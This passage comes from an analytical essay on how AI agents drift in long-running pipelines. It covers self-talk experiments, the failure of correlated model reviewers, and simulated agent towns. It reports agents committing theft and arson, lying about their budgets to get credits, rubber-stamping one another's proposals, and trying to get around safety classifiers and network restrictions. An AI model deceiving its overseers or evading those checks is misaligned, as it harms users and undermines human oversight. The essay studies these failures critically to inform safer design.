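If the gain is below 1, as most of the evidence suggests, the condition holds for any m up to 1. Resets then lower the level of drift but aren't needed to stop it growing without limit. Drift can still grow if m is above 1, meaning that the memory strengthens what it stores. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how this could happen. An agent repeatedly summarises its notes, and a user's mild preference gets a little stronger at each rewrite until the agent acts against what the user wanted. With g = 0.95 and m = 1.2, if the agent rewrites its notes every ten exchanges,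 m·gᵏ is 0.72 and drift settles. If it rewrites them every three exchanges, m·gᵏ is 1.03 and drift grows. Frequent resets would make this system worse, because each one triggers another rewrite.

Nobody has measured m directly, but several experiments bear on it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted. Other models then continued from one of its drifted histories for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not drifted on their own, mostly moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to it. The surviving share therefore depends on both the notes and the model that reads them. A handoff file would normally carry less than a whole history, but a pipeline that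 passes work from a cheap model to a stronger one has the same structure, and testing the stronger model alone would miss this inherited drift.

Compaction, in which the same agent carries on from a summary, seems to be a weak reset. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, copied the context at many points, and asked the copies unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A fresh instance tends to disclaim any preference, while one deep in a session may name Python. This drift averaged 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3, and across 169 compactions it changed by an average of −0.03. The researchers had decided in advance to count any change within 0.08 as no change. That margin is about half the average drift, so the result is consistent with an m anywhere from roughly a half to one and a half. The size of the drift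 is also uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even on its sign.

Errors can also outlast a full reset. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island without a task. The researchers cleared each agent's context every hour but kept its memory files, and the agents rarely deleted anything. One had recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock, and discovered its mistake only when it happened to try again from a greater height. When the researchers removed a false belief from an agent's files, the agent did better on a later test. But the files also contained useful techniques, and agents with 30 hours of notes generally beat newcomers. A company could reduce m to zero by deleting all notes, but it would lose what its agents had learned.

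### What checks miss

A reset removes drift whether or not anyone has noticed it, but a checkpoint works only if the reviewer notices the problem. If c independent checks each catch a problem with probability q, all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)ᶜ. Four such checks that each catch half of all problems together miss about 6%.

Suppose the four reviewers share a blind spot that covers 20% of problems. Those problems always get through, and so do about 6% of the rest, for a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625, or 25%. Six more reviewers with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 20%. One extra reviewer who also catches half of all problems, but lacks the blind spot, would halve it to 12.5%.

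Tests of models as judges suggest that 20% is a reasonable guess. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The average judge was wrong on about 325 items, so when one judge erred, the other eight all erred too in roughly 16% of cases. Kohli calculates that k judges count as k/(1 + (k − 1)·φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would count as more than about 2.6.

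Labelling sentences is very different from reviewing an agent's work, and people disagreed on some of the items. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A reviewer from another model family is therefore probably better than a second copy of the worker, which may share its blind spots, but is still far from independent.

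The formula also treats q as fixed, but the testers in Anthropic's approval-prompt experiment refused less often as a session went on. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, four independent checks would miss 56% of problems.

Checks and resets can be combined by having a reviewer who notices drift also delete the notes. Drift then carries over only when every check misses it, with probability p, and the average drift stays bounded if p·m·gᵏ is below 1. With the four independent checks, p is 6%, and for 50 exchanges at a gain of 1.1 the limit on m rises from 0.0085 to about 0.14. Over a long run, repeated checks make up for a reviewer's random lapses but not for a shared blind spot, so the 25% figure for reviewers with a shared blind spot can't be used as p. Drift that they cannot see at the first checkpoint will also get past them at the tenth, so in those cases p is 1 and the old limit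 of 0.0085 applies.

### What a single gain leaves out

A single gain can't describe several agents that read each other's output. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how one false claim spreads through such a group. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability r and passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. While few agents hold the claim, their number is multiplied by about (1 − r) + β·ρ per round, where ρ measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. The spread slows as fewer agents remain to adopt the claim, so this model has a ceiling that the linear recurrence lacks.

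If all n agents read one another, ρ is n − 1. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is 0 because no text returns. For a decentralised layout, the researchers' best fit was β = 0.37 and r = 0.025. With those values, drift among five agents that all read one another would initially grow by a factor of about 2.5 per round. A one-way chain can't sustain growth, but it can still pass an error from end to end, so fixed sequences of stages protect better against runaway drift than against a single bad input. With the fitted β of 0.92 for a layered layout, a claim that entered at the first of five stages would reach the last about 72% of the time, even if each stage read the previous one only once.

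Engineers may be able to estimate these quantities in a working pipeline. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input and used the results to predict how errors spread through the whole system. Across three base models and six workflows, the predicted and observed rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. Because the method predicts rankings, it could help a company choose the safer of two designs but not estimate how often either would fail. The errors studied were wrong answers to knowledge and reasoning questions, which may spread differently from a gradual change in conduct.

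Drift may not grow gradually. Ding and colleagues found drift at their first measurement, a tenth of the way into a session, and it declined slightly after that. This looks more like a switch into a different manner than a bias that compounds. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it the expected format restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested. If drift in conduct behaves the same way, long runs would be less dangerous than the recurrence implies, and the first few minutes would deserve more attention.

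The recurrence also assumes that an agent behaves the same whether or not it expects a check, and it models the amount of drift but not the harm it causes. An agent with drift of 0.3 that can only draft reports may do no damage, while one at 0.1 that can delete a database could do damage with a single bad decision. Harm depends on whether drift is high enough while the agent holds a dangerous permission, which can happen even if average drift over the run is low.

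## Experiments in which models talk without a task

Self-talk drew wide attention in May 2025, when Anthropic described it in the system card (the safety report published with a new model) for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's researchers had connected two instances of the model and given them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". They wanted to see what the model did when no user was steering it, because they were investigating whether it had preferences of its own.

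In 90–100% of the conversations, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The tone was always warm and enthusiastic. The instances moved from philosophy to lavish thanks, and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many contained Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It had not intentionally trained the model to do this, and it had seen the pattern in other Claude models too.

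The models turned early to the subject of consciousness in 90–100% of conversations, but Anthropic says only that "most" reached the spiritual stage. Ko and Geiping apply the 90–100% figure to the whole progression when they summarise the finding. Anthropic's word counts from 200 conversations suggest that the later stages varied more. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, but the most widespread emoji appeared in only about two thirds of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, roughly nine tenths of all the spirals in the sample.

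### The same model with a role, an exit or a user

Anthropic also reported how Opus 4 behaved under other conditions, so readers can see how much of the pattern persists.

| Setting | Other speaker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompt, 30 turns | Second instance | Consciousness in 90–100% of conversations, spiritual themes in most by the end |
| Open prompt, with the option to stop | Second instance | Similar talk of consciousness and gratitude, but the instances stopped after about 7 turns, before the spiritual stage |
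| Safety tests with an assigned task or role | Automated auditor | Spiritual bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations |
| Early testing with real users | Person | Joyful talk about consciousness in about 0.03% of conversations |

The 0.03% comes from two of Anthropic's figures. The company screened 250,000 conversations with an intermediate version of the model and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787. It placed 3.87% of these, or about 69 conversations, in a group about philosophical exploration of consciousness. The screen would miss calm discussions of the subject, so the true share is probably higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to approach the rate in self-talk.

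The 13% figure is the most relevant to pipelines because the model had a task in those conversations. It suggests that a task reduces this kind of drift but doesn't prevent it, and the same theme later appeared between agents running a small shop. But an auditor's messages are less effective at keeping a model on task than test results or a customer's records, because the auditor can follow the model into a new subject.

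One published example also shows that drift and harm are only loosely connected. An auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour from Claude, which began by planning a network of darknet servers with cryptocurrency laundering and biometric kill switches. By the end, it was writing lines in the style of Zen verse. The dangerous planning came before any drift, and the drift took the model away from it. In a legitimate job, the same change would probably have left the work unfinished.

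### Newer Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, with varied wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". They recorded the main topic of each conversation and how it ended.

The spiritual ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations instead centred on the model's uncertainty about its own experience.

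Most conversations still ended in some kind of loop. Sonnet 4.6 instances ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of conversations, and Opus 4.6 instances did so in 57%. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the instances remained coherent but kept returning to their inability to stop. In one excerpt, an instance promises to let the next message be the last word, but the exchange continues.

A theme that Anthropic had called "remarkably strong" therefore vanished within about a year, but models still tended to get stuck. This fits the explanation that self-talk amplifies whatever slight bias a model has, since new training can change the bias without stopping the amplification. It also means that results for one model are little help in predicting what its successor will drift towards.

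Anthropic's later system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for Claude Opus 5, and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (all 2026) have no section on self-interaction. All three test how well several agents perform together on coding tasks, which is closer to how customers use the models but measures success instead of drift.

### Debates between models from several companies

To test whether conversations between other models also end in characteristic ways, Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics from ProCon.org. They assigned one instance to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are all well behind the models companies can buy now.

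The researchers converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic, so the remainder reflected the speaker more than the topic. All the debates started in the same region because they opened the same way. Over the following turns, each model's debates moved towards a different region.

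Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these regions were with a basin separation score. Let W(A) be the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their own centre, which measures how spread out they are. Let d²(A,B) be the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of B, the nearest other model. The score is

S(A) = d²(A,B) / W(A)

The score ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its neighbour's.

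That threshold is too low, because the score can't fall below 1. If D is the distance between the centres of the two regions, then d²(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + D², and therefore

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

Two models whose final replies were spread over the same region would score 2. Four of the eight models (Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5) scored lower. Nemotron's score of 1.50 means that D² is at most half of W(A), so the centre of the neighbouring region is closer to Nemotron's centre than Nemotron's own replies typically are. This score doesn't show that the two regions are distinct, though they could be, since clouds of points in 384 dimensions can lie close together without mixing.

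The paths and two further checks give better evidence. When both instances were "discussants" with no side to defend, their conversations still separated into regions specific to each model. When the researchers repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, which change the chance element in a model's word choices, the runs ended in comparable places. The endings therefore don't seem to result from the assigned sides or from chance, although three seeds are few.

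The debates showed drift but little escalation. After every turn, the researchers had each instance rate its agreement with the statement from 1 to 5. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels and did not keep moving towards an extreme. Grok 4.1 was more supportive, while Claude Haiku 4.5 settled below the midpoint. This is evidence against models radicalising by default when they talk to themselves.

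### When different models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping also paired different models, and the two partners' endings were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model had talked to itself. On a scale from 0 (the model ends where it does in self-talk) to 1 (it ends where its partner does), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Some of this movement is probably noise. If a model's self-talk on a topic happened to end in an unusual place, a later run would tend to end nearer to its normal region, which could look like movement towards the partner.

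The models' manner of speaking changed along with their positions. A judge model scored each reply for traits such as flattery and agreement. By these scores, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners began to do so more as well. Anthropic had independently found the same habit in Haiku 4.5, which made the conversation its main topic in half of its conversations with itself. One group used debates on public policy and the other used open prompts, so the trait appeared in both kinds of conversation.

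A company might choose a reviewer model from a different vendor to get an independent opinion. These results suggest that a long exchange with the worker model could make the reviewer less independent, and that the effect depends on which models are paired. A reviewer that only reads the finished work once would have much less opportunity to pick up the worker's manner.

In the mixed debates, where a model's self-talk had ended was only a rough guide to where it ended with a different partner, even on the same topic and at the same length. Every model's ending moved sideways, in a direction unrelated to its partner, by an average of 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between the two self-talk endings. This was more than any model moved towards its partner.

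### Other ways to get stuck

Conversations can also end in simple repetition, even between two different models. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, connected Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, which different companies had trained separately. They started 50 conversations from sentences in novels, news reports, scientific papers and other sources, and let the models take 25 turns each. The models fell into repetition in 35 of the 50 conversations. One conversation began with train stations at night and ended in a list of local places the speaker liked to go to, such as the bank and the auto parts store.

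This experiment differs greatly from a production pipeline. Both models are base models, which predict the next words of a text and have no training as assistants. They had no instructions, and each received only the other's last reply, which was at most 50 tokens long, so a repeated phrase could fill most of what the next model read. The result shows how easily a loop can collapse when it gets no outside input, but the 70% rate is specific to this setup.

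More capable models tend to lock into a style before they repeat themselves word for word. The forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* includes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 that began with polite questions about how each forms its answers. Soon each was praising the other's metaphors and adding a grander one, and they concluded that their purpose might be to keep the mystery of consciousness unsolved. Only their wording escalated, and neither model proposed to do anything.

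Other models have different habits. Given five open-ended prompts and 30 turns, pairs of GPT-5.2 instances tended to design systems and then keep refining the rules. Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into strings of invented scientific-sounding words. Instances of OLMo, an open model, often kept saying goodbye in slightly different words without ever stopping. The endless refinement would be the hardest of these habits to notice in an office, because each new version looks like work. It could waste money and load a simple task with rules that nobody asked for.

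### What depends on the missing task

A topic is not enough to prevent these endings. When the prompt asked two GPT-5.2 instances to talk about climbing, they began normally but still ended in a loop. When the prompt forbade them to design systems, they complied for a while, but by turn 22 they had produced a branching decision procedure. When the prompt included both the topic and the prohibition, they kept to climbing but ended up analysing chains of failure as engineers would. A topic limits what the instances talk about but gives them no new facts and no way to tell when they have finished.

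Models don't reliably supply a task for themselves. In some conversations in the Mythos Preview tests, the instances began by inventing a small project, but according to Anthropic this structure faded within a few turns. The instances then either signalled that the conversation should end or fell into repetitive loops.

A model can also drift without a second model. Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview responded to a user who sent only "hi", over and over. The model was confused for about seven turns, then settled on a way to entertain itself, such as a serial story or a newsletter. It made this more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often with climaxes at round numbers. Eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or two, or a "hi". The user replied every turn but added no information, which suggests that drift depends more on the lack of new material than on the lack of a human. An agent could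 face similar conditions in production if its harness kept telling it to continue after the job was done.

The subject of the conversation also seems to matter. Ko and Geiping cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who identified an "Assistant Axis" in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The axis is a direction among these numbers that tracks how close the model is to its usual character as an assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models drift along it during long conversations, particularly when the conversation turns to the model's own nature or when the user is emotionally vulnerable.

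Two models with no task often talk about being models, a subject that tends to move them away from their usual character. Self-talk is therefore likely to exaggerate how far the same model would drift while processing invoices or repairing software. Conversations with vulnerable users can also cause drift, and these do occur in production. A health helpline or a debt-collection service may come closer to the conditions that cause drift than a coding pipeline does, even if its conversations are shorter.

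### What these conversations can predict

None of these experiments gave the models working tools, so the experiments could not record harmful acts. They measured themes, style, repetition and stated opinions. When the content became more extreme, it mostly became more mystical or elaborate, not more dangerous.

Developers have caught different problems in models doing real work. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Self-talk can't reveal this kind of failure because the models have no task to finish.

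The evidence most strongly supports the claim that a mechanism for drift exists. Models from several companies drifted when they kept responding to text that contained little new information, whether or not they had been assigned sides. Claude's spiritual ending disappeared in newer models, but this doesn't weaken the claim because those models fell into other loops. Engineers therefore have good reason to look for long stretches in which an agent reads little except its own output or another agent's.

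The rate of a behavior in self-talk can't be converted into its rate with real users. As a share of conversations in each setting, Opus 4 discussed consciousness in self-talk over 3,000 times as often as it had joyful conversations about consciousness with real users. This ratio is rough because the two measures are not identical. A multiplier fitted to Opus 4 would also have failed for its successors, which rarely made consciousness their main topic.

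It is still mostly unknown whether a model that drifts in conversation also drifts at work. The best sign that it might is that 13% of safety tests ended in spiritual bliss. Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation shows that a trait can persist across two kinds of talk, but neither kind involves tools or ends with a product that someone can check.

The most promising use of these experiments is to rank models, and this could be tested now. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the judge model gave Nemotron an agreement score of 0.84 out of 1 and Grok 4.1 a score of 0.12, even though half of the instances had instructions to oppose the statement. If such scores carry over, Nemotron should approve more bad work than Grok when both review the same finished jobs in the same harness. Ranking all the models from the debates by approval rate would show whether agreeableness in conversation predicts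 leniency when reviewing work. This would help a company choose a reviewer, but it wouldn't show how often that reviewer would fail.

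## Agent societies: simulated towns and an agent-only social network

The self-talk experiments gave models no environment to act in. In spring 2026 Emergence AI, a New York start-up that builds agents for companies, put groups of agents with tools and lasting memories in simulated towns for 15 days without human supervision. In two of the towns every agent died, and in a third the agents were still stealing and setting fires when the run ended.

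### How the towns worked

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini). The fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. All five towns had the same map, characters, rules and tools. Each character had a job, such as scientist, resource strategist or conflict mediator, but the town as a whole had no goal.

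At the start of each turn, the harness gave the agent a prompt with its role, location, needs and memories. The agent then called one tool at a time until it ended the turn. There were more than 120 tools, and some worked only in certain places, such as the voting tool, which worked only at the town hall. Three tools were for punching another agent, stealing its credits and setting a building on fire. The rules prohibited all three acts, but the software carried them out.

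Each agent's memory consisted of a timestamped log of events, a diary, and a record of its relationship with every other agent. All three persisted throughout the run, so an insult on the first day could still affect behaviour on the tenth.

Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the simulation permanently shut down any agent whose energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Every few days the agents pitched their recent achievements to each other and voted on who deserved more credits. An agent that won nothing could ask others for a gift or steal up to ten credits at once.

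Any agent could also propose a change to the town, such as a new article in the constitution, a new tool or the removal of a resident. If 70% voted in favour, a separate administrator agent carried it out.

### Results in the five towns

The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's blog post on the study. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues' paper. A crime is a completed punch, theft or arson. A confirmed deception is a false statement that the researchers checked against the simulation's records.

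| Town | Crimes | Crimes as a share of all actions | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5.3% | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 3 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 18 |

Gemini's crime total is nearly four times Grok's, mostly because the Gemini agents lived longer. All the Grok agents were dead after about four days, and until then both towns averaged roughly 46 crimes a day.

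The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes because they did very little. They cast no votes, failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. Agents can therefore commit few bad acts and still fail, as an insurance agent would if it avoided wrongly approving claims by approving none.

The Claude town was peaceful and busy. Its agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, and over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Emergence AI describes this as a rubber stamp. This voting pattern is one more reason to doubt checkpoints where one instance of a model approves another's work.

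The Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the ledger showed that it still had some. The count of 18 overstates how often this happened, since the same claim sent to five neighbours counts five times, and the town had ten agents active for the full run. Still, Claude would rank best of these models on crime and worst on this count of deceptions. Deceptions matter more for most companies, because a business can leave out an arson tool but can't remove an agent's ability to make false statements about its own budget or progress.

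The agents talked about wrongdoing much more often than they carried it out. The Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. The automated classifier they used to find deceptions also flagged many true statements, such as accurate complaints about thefts. In the mixed town, only 12 of the classifier's 28 flags were correct. A company that monitored its agents with a similar classifier would need to check the flags against records before trusting the counts.

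### How much of this was drift

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. The log of the Grok town doesn't fit this well. One agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back in the same minute, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. That looks like the model's immediate response to the setting, and a one-afternoon test would have found it.

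The Gemini town is harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues describe its cumulative crimes as a nearly straight line, meaning that the daily rate hardly changed. The raw output of their classifier does rise, from about 36 flagged actions a day in the first week to about 73 in the last. However, the classifier also counted failed attempts and diary entries about old crimes, and both the diaries and the number of things to write about grew during the run.

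In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or the population may have begun to restrain itself. Emergence AI's post gives a simpler reason, that seven of the ten agents had died by then.

The most useful claim for companies is that the towns diverged within the first week and that their outcomes were essentially settled by then. If this holds, an operator could predict where a new deployment was heading by watching it for a few days. But two of the five towns had died out by the end of that week, so their outcomes were trivially settled. The researchers also chose the outcome labels after seeing the full runs. Most importantly, nothing in the first week pointed to the deceptions in the Claude town, where the classifier flagged no actions for nine days and then 29 over the rest of the run. Emergence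 AI says it ran each configuration several times, so it could test the claim properly by forecasting one run's outcome from its first week, using only the other runs as a guide.

### Claude agents among other models

In its post, Emergence AI says that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. It also says that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, which it calls normative drift. Press accounts, including Desmarais (2026), *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, repeated the finding.

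The misconduct in the logs was much smaller in scale. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had been burning down buildings for days, including Kade's home and the town library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rules. It published a statistical analysis of the town's violence and built a monument to the dead.

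In the all-Claude town, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, the expected number of violations in that many actions is 1.3, so a clean record would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The clean record of all ten Claude agents is better evidence of a difference between the towns, but no agent in their town was burning down houses. Retaliation against an arsonist may be a fixed tendency of the model that the peaceful town never triggered, in which case Kade did not learn it from its neighbours.

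The largest change went in the opposite direction. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and in 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. Violence in the Grok town ran in chains of retaliation, so another possible explanation is that these chains ended when a Grok agent's target did not hit back. If so, the gain in the recurrence would be a property of the pair of agents rather than of either one alone.

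The roles may also have made a difference, since Grok ran only three of the ten characters in the mixed town. But the researchers point out that the risk researcher character broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when run on Grok and in 0.07% when run on Claude.

These comparisons are the best reason to take the study seriously, because they suggest that an agent's behavior depends partly on which other agents are in its environment. Testing one model alone can't show this. But the Claude agents barely changed after two weeks beside the most violent agents in the town, so the comparisons don't support the stronger claim that bad behavior generally spreads to good models.

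### The argument over designed incentives

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed the town to reward crime. In the prompt, they told agents that they could restore their "influence" by asserting dominance, for instance with a punch, but also that physical violence was criminal. They listed theft among the ways to handle credits, with a warning that it was illegal and risky. They reserved the arson tool for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". They instructed the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist to take what it could. Akkil and colleagues say that they supplied the harmful tools to create moral dilemmas.

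This makes the rates useless as forecasts. The crime count is the number of calls to three tools, so removing those tools would have reduced it to zero in every town without changing the models. More grants or slower energy loss might also have had a large effect. The prompts also cast each agent as a character in a town, and a model may break rules more readily when playing a part in a story than when processing a customer's refund.

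But the incentives don't explain the differences between the towns, because every model received the same ones. Claude agents had the same arson tool and shortage of credits as the others, but never used the tool. The instructions didn't fully determine behaviour either. In the mixed town, the conflict mediator, a Gemini agent, had the role that came closest to an order to fight, and it committed 3 violations. Two other Gemini agents, the resource strategist and the behaviour analyst, committed 216 between them.

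Production agents also face conflicts between a goal and a rule, such as a deadline and a security policy. They seldom have a tool labelled as a crime, but a coding agent with command-line access can still delete a database. The simulated towns measured how each model handled a conflict in which breaking the rule had an obvious reward. It is reasonable to expect the models to rank similarly in comparable conflicts in production, though nobody has tested this.

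The order also deserves little weight, because the published figures come from one representative run of each town. The researchers say that the general pattern was the same across runs but that specific numbers varied, and they don't present the results as a ranking of models. To keep costs down, they used cheap, fast versions of the models, and they ran Grok without its reasoning mode. Much stronger models have since superseded all of these. Even the counts for a single run are uncertain. The mixed town has 352 crimes in the company's post and 237 in the paper, which also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The paper excludes failed attempts, which might explain its lower total.

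In response to the criticism that such simulations are artificial, Akkil and colleagues argue that short tests are less realistic. They compare the usual benchmark to an exam, and argue that customer-service fleets, research assistants and agents that manage infrastructure run continuously, alongside other agents whose behaviour their operators may not control. They reject constant human review as a remedy because it would slow the agents to human speed. Two of the company's leaders made the same case in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). Co-founder Ravi Kokku asked how a company would know, six months from now, whether its agents were drifting from their goals. Prasenjit Dey, who heads the company in India, noted that one business may use agents from several suppliers, some less well tested than others.

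They are right that such deployments exist and that few tests last for weeks. But a service can run for months while each of its agents runs for minutes and has nothing like the diary where Kade could record who had burned its house. Their reply is stronger when agents share a memory store or a message channel for weeks.

Outside researchers have said little in the press about whether the results apply to real deployments. Desmarais quotes only the company's researchers, as does Angelo (2026) in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. Angelo treats the results as a warning to businesses that automate whole processes, and cites a Deloitte survey in which only 21% of companies reported mature governance of agents. The independent source in Shaastra is Adam Binksmith, co-founder of the British non-profit AI Digest, which has run its own group of agents for more than a year. Binksmith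 argues that long-term behaviour needs study because people now hand over whole tasks. This argument supports the experiment's purpose but not its findings. AI Digest's 15 agents have mostly cooperated, with some frustration and deception.

According to Verdict, the company concludes that safeguards inside the model are insufficient and that agents need guardrails based on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that the software can't take certain actions. Hard limits on what a harness permits are sensible, and the towns' software enforced a small one by refusing any vote cast away from the town hall. But the study never compared towns with and without verified limits on harmful tools, so the recommendation doesn't follow from the results.

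### Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for thousands of agents with different owners. It opened on January 28, 2026, with posting reserved for AI agents. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, a harness that wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. Each agent stores its personality and memories in files, and the forum is a very large channel that the agents share. Within days, agents had debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and treats all participants as AI.

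That last assumption is doubtful. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news outlet 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the busiest account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. That pace suggests automation, but the study did not verify that all the accounts were non-human.

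Li tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its wake-up schedule should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular intervals. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, so a perfectly regular agent scores 0. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with scores above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

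Both figures probably understate autonomy. If an agent wakes on schedule but posts only with probability p each time, its score is √(1 − p), which falls below 0.5 only when it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. The site was also offline for 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted every four hours for 14 days, except for one 48-hour gap, would score about 1.1 and look human-influenced if the calculation included that gap. Li's supporting evidence is that accounts with irregular timing came back first after the shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again. This shows that those owners were paying attention, but not that they wrote the posts.

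Li's finding about individual episodes is more reliable because it concerns individual accounts. Of six that went viral, none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four traced back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed a suggestion built into the platform, and one was mixed. Moltbook therefore can't give a rate of spontaneous hostility, because people prompted an unknown share of the hostile posts and the number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many were active.

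The conversations were also far too short for the kind of drift seen in self-talk. In an early sample, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that 94.6% of posts received a comment, typically within 24 seconds, but only 6.5% of comments received a reply. The longest chain was five replies deep, whereas human threads on Reddit commonly reach ten or more. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), which covers the first week, likewise found evidence that exchanges started more readily than they continued. Later data in *Form Without Function* (2026) include one chain 48 replies deep, but such chains were rare, and the median agent contributed only four posts or comments.

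Li also measured how quickly the characteristics of an opening post faded as agents replied. The half-life was 0.58 replies in threads seeded by people and 0.72 in autonomous ones, so each reply kept roughly 30% to 38% of what came before. If drift faded as quickly, the gain would be well below 1 and a bias would die out almost at once. But the measure concerns the content of posts, and influence could also spread outside the threads. An agent can read a popular post, save it to its memory file and write something similar elsewhere. According to Li, an earlier analysis found that about a third of all messages were duplicates of viral templates, which suggests that copying spread more text than conversation did.

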